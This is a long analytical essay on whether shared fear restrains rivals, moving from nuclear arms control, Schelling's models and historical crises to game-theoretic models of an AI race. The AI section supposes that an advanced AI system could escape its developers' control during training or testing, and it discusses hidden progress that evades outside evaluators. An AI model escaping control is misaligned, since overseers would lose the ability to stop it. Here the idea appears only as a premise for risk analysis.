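Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein mention reports at the time of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was one, it produced no result. In August, with the six months up, a source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).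 In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending the treaty: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American worries that the arsenal was too small to deal with China as well. SIPRI's estimates show the difficulty with a three-way deal:

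| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,300 | January 2025 |
| United States | about 3,700 | January 2025 |
| China | about 620 | January 2026 |

The United States wants China in the next arms control agreement, but China refuses to join because its arsenal is so much smaller. A common ceiling at the American level would let China expand its arsenal sixfold, while a freeze at present numbers would permanently hold China to a sixth of the American arsenal. Each position makes sense for a government that fears falling behind, and neither implies that the government has stopped fearing nuclear war.

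The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, even after the chair cut the draft to the most basic principles. Perry World House says nuclear-armed states are focusing on deterrence instead of cooperation. The United States is developing a national missile defense called Golden Dome. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in August that Washington wanted "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal, and China tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in July.

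The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, which now obscures a rise in the number available for use. Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) summarizes SIPRI's figures for January 2026. The world had about 12,187 warheads, around 50 fewer than a year earlier, because the United States and Russia were still dismantling retired ones. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, some 130 more than the year before. About 4,012 were deployed with operational forces, up by about 100.

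On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026) observes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the only war the leaders mentioned was a nuclear one that has not happened. Their countries, along with Britain and France, had endorsed the same statement in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

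The sentence still means something. Since 2022 Russia has fought Ukraine, which NATO governments arm and finance, but Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI found that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Even so, this was a conventional conflict between two nuclear powers, which should hardly ever happen if the theory of the nuclear revolution is right.

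The record since 1945 therefore supports a narrower precedent than people usually invoke. Fear of shared catastrophe has been a strong reason not to use nuclear weapons, and that restraint has so far survived the end of the treaties. Restraint in building them was partial even at its best and depended on the state of the rivalry, and the governments that accepted it could also abandon it. The fear never ended the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. They kept competing over missiles, submarines and allies even as they agreed that they must never fight a nuclear war.

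## How shared fear fails or makes things worse

Two governments can both dread a nuclear war and still make one more likely. One may use the other's fear to win concessions, or each may decide to strike before the other does. Confidence that nobody will start a nuclear war may encourage smaller wars. Rivals who agree about a danger may still bring it about because they do not know what would trigger it.

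### Profiting from a rival's fear

In a game of chicken, the driver who seems less afraid wins. Nuclear states cannot easily exploit this, because threatening to start a nuclear war means threatening suicide, and the rival will probably think it is a bluff. Schelling described a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government does something that might lead to war through accident, panic or misunderstanding, and waits for its rival to back down.

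Schelling gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe the threat. If the first starts rocking the boat, the second has a reason to row, but only because the rocking is dangerous and the boat may tip over even though neither wants it to. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where nobody can be sure how many more steps are safe.

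Suppose countries A and B both claim a city worth 30 to each of them, and every week of the crisis carries a 1 percent chance of war. If A thinks war would do it 1,000 worth of harm on the same scale, each week does it 10 worth of harm on average, so the city is worth at most three weeks of risk. If B thinks war would do it only 500 worth of harm, it can hold out for six. Once A knows this, it should give way immediately. B wins because it is less afraid, or because it has convinced A that it is. Governments therefore have a reason to hide their fear, which makes it harder for them to discover that they share it.

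Richard Nixon tried to frighten Soviet leaders in October 1969, hoping they would press North Vietnam to accept his terms for ending the war. He had been Eisenhower's vice president and believed that nuclear threats against China had ended the Korean War. Eisenhower believed it too, and told Lyndon Johnson in 1965 that he had sent the warning through India's prime minister. The State Department searched its files and found no message that specific, according to documents published by Burr and Kimball (2015).

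Nixon and Kissinger first planned an early November attack that would mine North Vietnam's harbors and bomb its cities. Nixon gave up the plan, partly because of the huge antiwar demonstrations coming that autumn, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead. From October 13 to 30, bomber crews stood ready on the ground, missile submarines put to sea, and American warships followed Soviet freighters bound for North Vietnam. In the last few days, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons circled over eastern Alaska. Kissinger later explained that the president liked to push "so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy.

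The orders themselves weakened the threat. Earle Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) describes the planned actions as "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening". The White House wanted to unsettle Soviet leaders without any danger of provoking a confrontation, and it hardly seems to have unsettled them. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) reports no sign of acute Soviet concern and suggests that other events, such as a coup in Somalia, better explain most of the unusual movements. Burr and Kimball find no effect on Soviet policy toward Vietnam or on Hanoi's position in the peace talks.

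The alert did create some danger. It coincided with High Heels, a yearly exercise in which American officials practiced sending nuclear orders. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while real American forces were going on alert. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in Washington. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, call the operation "the worst of all worlds" because it was ineffective and dangerous. They also describe commanders resisting or ignoring some of the president's orders and carrying out others more vigorously than he had intended.

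The commanders did not know what the alert was for. Wheeler, the country's most senior officer, complained afterward that he could not judge its success without knowing its objectives. Even State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not determine the alert's purpose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). They considered a second explanation, that Nixon was warning the Soviets not to attack China's nuclear sites.

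The evidence for Vietnam is better. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002) quotes a diary entry in which Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote that Kissinger was using "signal-type activity" to try to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. But it is hard to see how Soviet officers could have worked out from the activity alone what Washington wanted of them.

A bold government can exploit fear only so far, because it shares the risk it creates. That may be why Nixon kept his alert so mild. Schelling also thought it was easier to use a shared danger to keep something than to take it. A driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash, while a driver who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it. A frightened state that is only defending what it has therefore needs less nerve than a rival demanding a change. This advantage helps less in an arms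 race, where the existing position changes every year.

### Striking first out of fear

Schelling's gunfighters each had a reason to draw first. He described the same problem in the case of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

We can put numbers on the same problem between two states. Say that A and B both want peace, but either could destroy most of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Peace costs A nothing. War costs it 10 if its own surprise attack succeeds, 60 if both sides attack at once and 150 if B surprises it. If *p* is the chance that B will attack, A's average losses are:

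- holding back: 150*p*
- attacking: 10(1 − *p*) + 60*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 10 percent. Above that, A does better by starting a war it does not want.

Schelling asked whether suspicion could feed on itself between two rational governments that both knew the basic risk of an irrational or accidental attack. In his first model it could not. If that risk is 2 percent on each side, below the model's 10 percent threshold for attacking, each government holds back and knows that the other will too. If the risk is above 10 percent, both attack at once.

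Suspicion reinforces itself when fear makes a government more likely to attack by mistake, which can happen when it relies on warning systems. An officer who demands strong evidence before ordering retaliation may respond too late to a real attack, while one who accepts weak evidence may mistake a seagull on the radar for a bomber. A more worried government will therefore accept weaker evidence. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same.

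In the table, each side starts with a 2 percent risk of attacking by mistake and becomes more dangerous in response to the risk it sees in the other:

| Risk added for each percentage point seen in the rival | Level at which each side's risk settles |
|---|---|
| None | 2 percent |
| 0.5 points | 4 percent |
| 0.75 points | 8 percent |
| 0.9 points | 20 percent |

In the last row, the risk for both sides rises from 2 percent to 3.8, then to 5.4, and keeps climbing. It passes 10 percent well before it settles, and at that point both would rather attack, even though neither has become greedier or learned of anything threatening in the other's plans.

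Weapons that can survive a first strike remove most of the incentive to strike first. If B could retaliate with nearly all its weapons, A's losses in a war might be 140 if A strikes first, 145 if both strike at once and 150 if B strikes first. A should hold back unless it is about 97 percent sure that B will attack. Both sides can also wait for better evidence, which weakens the spiral of fear.

In June 1967, Egypt's and Israel's air forces were both vulnerable to surprise attack. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on June 5 and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours, much of it on the ground. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack, and Israel had other reasons to fight, including the blockade. But the advantage of striking first gave Israel's leaders a strong reason not to wait to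 see whether Egypt would attack.

On November 9, 1979, American officers' screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The officers had time to check the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The fairly calm relations between the two countries that week may have contributed to their caution. It also helped that the United States had submarines at sea that such an attack could not have destroyed.

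Schelling concluded from his model that a state may be better off if its own surprise attacks are less likely to succeed, because its rival will then be less nervous. The state may even gain by paying for the rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

The two sides could also agree to demand stronger evidence before retaliating, but neither could easily check that the other was complying. Satellite photographs of missile silos don't show what standard of proof an officer will apply in a crisis, so one side might not discover that the other had cheated until war had begun.

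### Small wars under a nuclear peace

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that secure nuclear forces could make smaller wars more likely, an idea scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, a limited attack is less dangerous, so a government may decide to fight for something it wants.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a small attack that stayed small and lose 1,000 from one that led to nuclear war. If the chance of escalation is 2 percent, the average gain is 9.8 and the average loss is 20, so the attack is not worth making. If the chance falls to half a percent, the average gain is 9.95 and the average loss is 5, so the attack becomes worth making. Reducing the chance of escalation has then brought on the small war and raised the overall risk of nuclear war from zero, when nobody attacked,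 to half a percent.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, their prime ministers met in Lahore and declared that having these weapons increased their responsibility to avoid conflict. That winter, Pakistani soldiers were crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, to occupy mountain posts above the Indian town of Kargil. India discovered them in May 1999 and lost more than 500 soldiers driving them back. Its air force had orders not to cross the line. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting Bill Clinton in Washington on July 4.

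Pakistan's generals apparently expected nuclear weapons to keep the fighting at Kargil small. S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that Pakistan was relying on the danger of escalation to hold India back and bring in foreign mediators. The paradox, which Kargil seems to illustrate, assumes instead that both sides are confident a war will stay conventional. With that confidence, Kapur argued, India could have used its larger army to invade Pakistan, as it had in 1965. His account is closer to Schelling's boat-rocking than to Snyder's paradox. India's refusal to cross the line supports his account, but India also had another reason for restraint, since staying on its own side won it international sympathy.

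The fighting of May 2025 fits neither explanation as easily. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and over the next three days the two countries exchanged drone, missile and artillery fire. India's strikes on air bases took the fighting close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. A ceasefire began on May 10.

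This time India, the stronger country, acted as though it could fight without causing a nuclear war. Narendra Modi, its prime minister, said afterward that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". That fits the paradox, but Pakistan's behavior fits Kapur's account better. On May 10 Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defense minister then said it had not taken place. American officials, who had at first kept their distance, were by then pressing both governments to stop.

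India had also gone further each time. In 2016 it said its soldiers had raided just across the Line of Control, in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit major air bases. Its leaders may have learned that the risk of nuclear war was smaller than they had feared. But Schelling warned against this kind of inference, since surviving one round of Russian roulette is very little evidence that the game is safe.

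Nuclear weapons may have mattered less here than either theory assumes. India and Pakistan fought three wars, and India seized the Siachen Glacier in Kashmir in 1984, all before either country openly tested a nuclear weapon. Drones and precise missiles have also made limited attacks easier.

Studies of many countries have not settled whether the paradox holds. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were less likely to fight major wars but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 and found no significant effect on either. There are so few pairs of nuclear states that how a researcher treats one conflict, such as Kargil, can greatly affect the result.

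The paradox does not make secure arsenals a mistake. A vulnerable arsenal might discourage border wars, but it would do so by making every border incident a possible reason for a first strike.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Researchers cannot run experiments on nuclear crises, but they have tested how groups respond to the risk of a shared loss. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues had 30 groups of six students play a game about climate change. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what was left of their money. If it fell short, they risked losing it all, and that risk was high, medium or low depending on the version of the game.

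Reaching the target took an average of €20 from each student, so we can compare what they could expect from paying and from not paying:

| Chance of losing everything | Average kept if all pay half | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students facing a 10 percent risk were right not to pay, at least if they cared only about the money. Those facing a 90 percent risk would have kept five times as much by cooperating. The size of the danger clearly mattered, but half the groups facing the higher risk still failed, most of them narrowly.

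Later experiments with the game examined who pays. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent game and added groups in which some people started with €20 and others with as much as €60. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed disproportionately. In both experiments, some people could rely on others to prevent the loss. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, cooperative players were more willing to keep paying after their group fell behind if they could share their feelings and expectations, but communication had no effect on committed free riders.

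In Milinski's game, everyone knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to prevent the loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this amount. They put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the rest €1. Every chip contributed also paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips to avoid the catastrophe, each member lost about €15. The students first made non-binding pledges, then contributed once.

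| What the students knew | Chips needed | Average chips given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger point and the loss | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The danger point, but not the exact loss | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss, but not the danger point | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the point at which the loss began ruined it. When students did not know that point, they pledged an average of about 16 chips each and gave about 8. A group total of 200 chips would have made the group completely safe and left each student with €30, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything.

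Uncertainty about the danger point makes each chip less valuable in preventing catastrophe. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and has 150, a student who takes one back saves €1 but loses €15. If the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, taking back one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The student still saves €1 but loses €0.20 on average, €0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 that the chip would have paid. Every student has the same reason to take back another chip, so the group ends up in a prisoner's dilemma.

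On these figures, the temptation disappears if the range of possible danger points is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide. Reducing the uncertainty may therefore do little for cooperation until the range is narrow enough. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) found that groups did even worse when they did not know the odds, although early and credible commitments helped.

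A larger loss can also overcome the uncertainty. With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to exceed €95 for a student to do better by giving the last chip. Even then, as in a stag hunt, each student should pay only if the others will. A vague danger can therefore restrain people, but it has to be several times worse than a clear one.

Fear restrained the superpowers less in building nuclear weapons than in using them. Another reason for this may be that the danger point in a buildup is vague, since no particular missile is the one that will cause a war.

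States differ from groups of students in ways that could help or hurt cooperation. The students played once, for small sums, and could not inspect or punish one another, whereas governments can watch a rival for years and respond if it cheats. But a state might gain from a rival's ruin or demand concessions by threatening to bring on the catastrophe, which no student could do. In the first condition, two groups failed, each because a single student broke a pledge, and a rival state may have much stronger reasons to break one. The experiments are better evidence about the effect of not knowing exactly where the danger point lies than about how often governments would succeed.

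Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators change countries' incentives instead of relying on fear of the danger point. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so each country has a reason to join regardless of what it believes about the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union traded too little to threaten each other in this way. The main way either could punish the other for breaking an arms treaty was to start building weapons again, which hurt both.

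Rivals can also draw a clear line where no natural one exists, such as by limiting missile launchers. This can make brinkmanship harder too. Schelling imagined a driver trying to frighten an armed hitchhiker by speeding. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could not use speed as a threat, because no speed would carry a moderate risk. But with a clear line, each side also knows how much it can get away with. If India and Pakistan knew exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response, both could fight more confidently just below that point.

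## What formal models of an AI race agree and disagree about

Nobody knows where the danger begins in a race to build advanced AI, or exactly what it would look like. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, had both tested hydrogen bombs and could work out what a war would do. Nobody has built superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, or seen a full loss of control, in which such a system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Researchers therefore have to study this race with models whose main quantities nobody can yet measure. In all of these models, two rational governments can race toward an outcome neither wants, but the models differ on whether a greater danger would stop them.

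### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The superpowers could build nuclear warheads for decades and survive because they never fired them at each other. But an AI system might escape its developers' control during training or testing, before anyone had decided to use it against a rival. If building the technology is what causes the disaster, governments would have to hold back from building it, which is the kind of restraint that fear of nuclear war produced least reliably.

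Experts also disagree about how likely the disaster is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. Typical forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5 percent. If the rival is holding back, a 5 percent risk justifies restraint only when the catastrophe is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. The required ratio falls to nine at a 10 percent risk and to just under six at 15 percent.

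The winner of an AI race may also keep its advantage for longer than the four years that the American atomic monopoly lasted. Advocates of racing often expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains one reason for this belief. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, including AI research, so it might improve itself so quickly that a small lead became an enormous one. The two sides could not then escape a prisoner's dilemma through repeated play.

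### Whether another racer adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the starting point for this work. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to one another. Knowing more about each other's progress can also make them less careful, because teams that know they are close have the most to gain from taking risks. But in the model, disaster is no worse for a team than defeat by its worst enemy, so the model cannot show what happens when teams fear a shared catastrophe more than losing.

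Later models drop that limit. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. It gains *A*, and the other gains a smaller amount, *B*, from adopting the technology later. Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay *c*, the cost of the catastrophic risk. Accelerating against a slower rival is worthwhile if

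(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points (*x*). Accelerating alone is then worth 2, a quarter of the difference of 8 between winning and coming second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 2, and in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint is stable, if it is more than 2. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation becomes possible once the cost of risky AI exceeds the first-mover advantage. In this example, the cost needs to exceed only a quarter of that advantage, because accelerating improves a country's odds without guaranteeing victory.

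But accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however high *c* is, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the full danger. In this model, danger can make restraint possible but cannot guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion from the same feature. In his model, two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. The technology is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It works safely with probability π, and if it fails, each country loses *D*. The country that comes second gets a share *S* of the value.

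| | Average result |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* |
| Come second | *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D* |

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both rows, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], which does not include *D* at all. Here is what that means if deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing:

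| Loss from disaster (*D*) | *V* at which going first beats coming second | *V* at which deploying is worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region". If *V* is 30 and *D* is 100, a country that deploys loses 6 on average. It deploys anyway, because it would lose 20 on average by coming second. The region grows as the disaster gets worse.

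Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war is a reason to wait rather than strike. In Tan's AI race, a country that waits suffers the same disaster when its rival's system fails.

The argument depends on the rival being about to deploy regardless of what the country does. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. His comparison therefore leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, just as the British memorandum of 1903 left out the possibility that neither Britain nor Russia would build a railway. In the example, each country would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than losing 6.

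Greater danger does slow Tan's race if it means a higher chance of failure. If π falls from 80 to 40 percent, the value at which countries rush to deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25, because the winner is less likely to enjoy the prize. This weakens his prediction that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not deter anyone. Under his formula, an accident that made both governments less confident in their systems would make them wait longer.

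Fear can also speed up the race. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With *D* at 100, going first is worth an extra 10 because it makes disaster less likely. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if the technology had almost no other value. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". Both countries can have this incentive at once if each thinks its own system is safer.

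One of Tan's remedies is a deposit that a country would pay in advance and forfeit if it were the first to deploy and had no independent safety certificate. To make the country weigh the full harm, the deposit has to be 2*D*, the combined loss of both countries. In the example, that raises the value needed for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, but he thinks smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. A government could impose such a rule on companies, but no authority could collect the money from the United States or China.

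In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing makes catastrophe slightly less likely even if the rival races. Each country either pauses or races. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. If two equally capable countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, and capability largely determines who wins, the one that races wins 82 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then about 12 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

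Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of catastrophe, *C*, against it. *W* is how much the loser gives up compared with the winner, *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and σ is the uncertainty about who will win. With *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ, their conditions for two equal countries are:

- pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e⁻ᵇ) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1
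- pause if the rival races: *C* ≥ *sW*(eᵇ − 1) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1

When *W* is 1, *s* is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race ("Preemption" in the paper). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

A fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one country is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 in the model's units, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries choose the same pace. At that lead, when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the rival races, whatever the other does. The rival races because doing so against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

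The thresholds for equal countries change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change | *C* needed if the rival pauses | *C* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner harder to predict (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* is 0.7, not 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5 percent risk, not 15 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the last row, a lower risk makes it easier to pause against a racing rival, because countries in the model gain speed only by giving up safety. A country that takes less risk gains less speed, so a rival that pauses is less likely to lose.

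In the paper's model, one country still wins when both pause, and a winner that paused carries no risk. A pause therefore means slow, perfectly safe development. The paper presents its result as a case for a moratorium, but under a real moratorium neither country would get superintelligence. Mutual restraint in the model gives each country an even chance at the whole prize, worth 0.5 on average. If it were worth 0.25 instead and nothing else changed, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

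### Seeing a rival slow down

A country that sees its rival slow down may be willing to slow down too, but it cannot respond this way in a model where both choose once, at the same time. Abraham and colleagues also studied a race with many rounds, in which the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If AGI is far off, those returns matter more than the final prize. This helps cooperation if a steady pace earns more than racing while the other does not, and hurts it if a steady pace earns less. Each country can also threaten to race forever if the other starts racing. If AGI is distant enough, that threat works as long as both earn more from a steady pace than from a mutual race.

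Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repeated play. His models of the United States and China begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side sabotages the other, and repeating the game makes the competition worse. He finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.

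*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. While the more advanced developer is above that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both developers' profits. Developers can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as the safe level rises.

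Suppose a year of racing raises a developer's own profits by about 20 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent. Safety research moves half as fast as a racing developer, and both developers discount future profits at 12 percent a year. If the risk above the safe level is constant, the model gives these results:

| Yearly risk above the safe level | Stable behavior |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
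| 5 to 10 percent | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10 percent | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If safety research moved 80 percent as fast as a racing developer, the two cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because racing would offer less extra growth and a smaller danger would outweigh it.

Greater danger can end the race in this model because risk depends only on the most advanced system. A developer that is ahead can wait at the safe level while its rival catches up, and nobody is in danger while it waits. If the risk is high enough, this safe period is worth the lost lead even if the rival never slows down. In the middle range of risk it is not worth the lead, but the difference can be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, a developer with a small lead scores 0.3448 by racing against a rival that keeps racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. Both would do better if each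 expected the other to slow down.

Hidden progress makes this harder. If a developer can keep its newest systems secret, it can race while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the developer has a lead that the rival can never close, because both will then race at full speed. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay in discovery that pacing can survive:

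| Yearly risk above the safe level | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.5 percent | 1.5 years |
| 6 percent | 3 years |
| 7 percent | 6.5 years |
| 10 percent or more | Any delay |

Developers that see only a modest danger therefore need to discover cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track a developer's internal progress. But in this part of their model, they assume that a hidden system cannot cause a disaster until its owner deploys it. If a system can escape during testing, the table understates the danger of secrecy.

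Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can each stop for good, but neither is sure that the other would ever be willing to. In one example, racing would lead to disaster after about a year on average. If each developer sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the outcome depends on how long it takes, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped. If it takes more than about 2.3 years, both may stop at once, though they may also race forever. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, neither ever stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

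Cooperation breaks down at medium detection speeds because each developer loses little by racing until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, a developer can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow before much harm is done. Tan thinks monitoring would calm a race while both countries are far from AGI, but that near the end a country that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Inspectors good enough to discourage secret projects might still be too slow to persuade a developer to stop first.

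Stopping also has to remove the danger. If dangerous systems remain in use after development stops, Fudenberg and Koh find that developers already facing a high risk have less reason to avoid adding to it. Suppose another year of racing would raise profits by 20 percent and add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk, at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the existing risk is 1 percent a year, the added risk cuts a developer's expected future profits by a quarter, so it stops. If the existing risk is 10 percent, the added risk cuts them by only about 12 percent, and the developer keeps racing because the existing risk has already lowered the profits it can expect.

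### What the loser keeps

The race in Tan's model is hard to stop partly because the loser gets nothing. His other remedy is a windfall clause, in which the winner promises the loser a share of the gains. In the example with a loss of 100, promising the loser 40 percent has the same effect as the enormous deposit and raises the value needed for deployment to 62.5. With an even split, neither country has any reason to rush. But the winner would have to keep this promise after becoming powerful enough to break it, which makes the clause least reliable for the countries that most need it.

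Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination. If it did not, losing would be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist together and catch up in time. The race would also have no clear finish line, just as economic growth has none.

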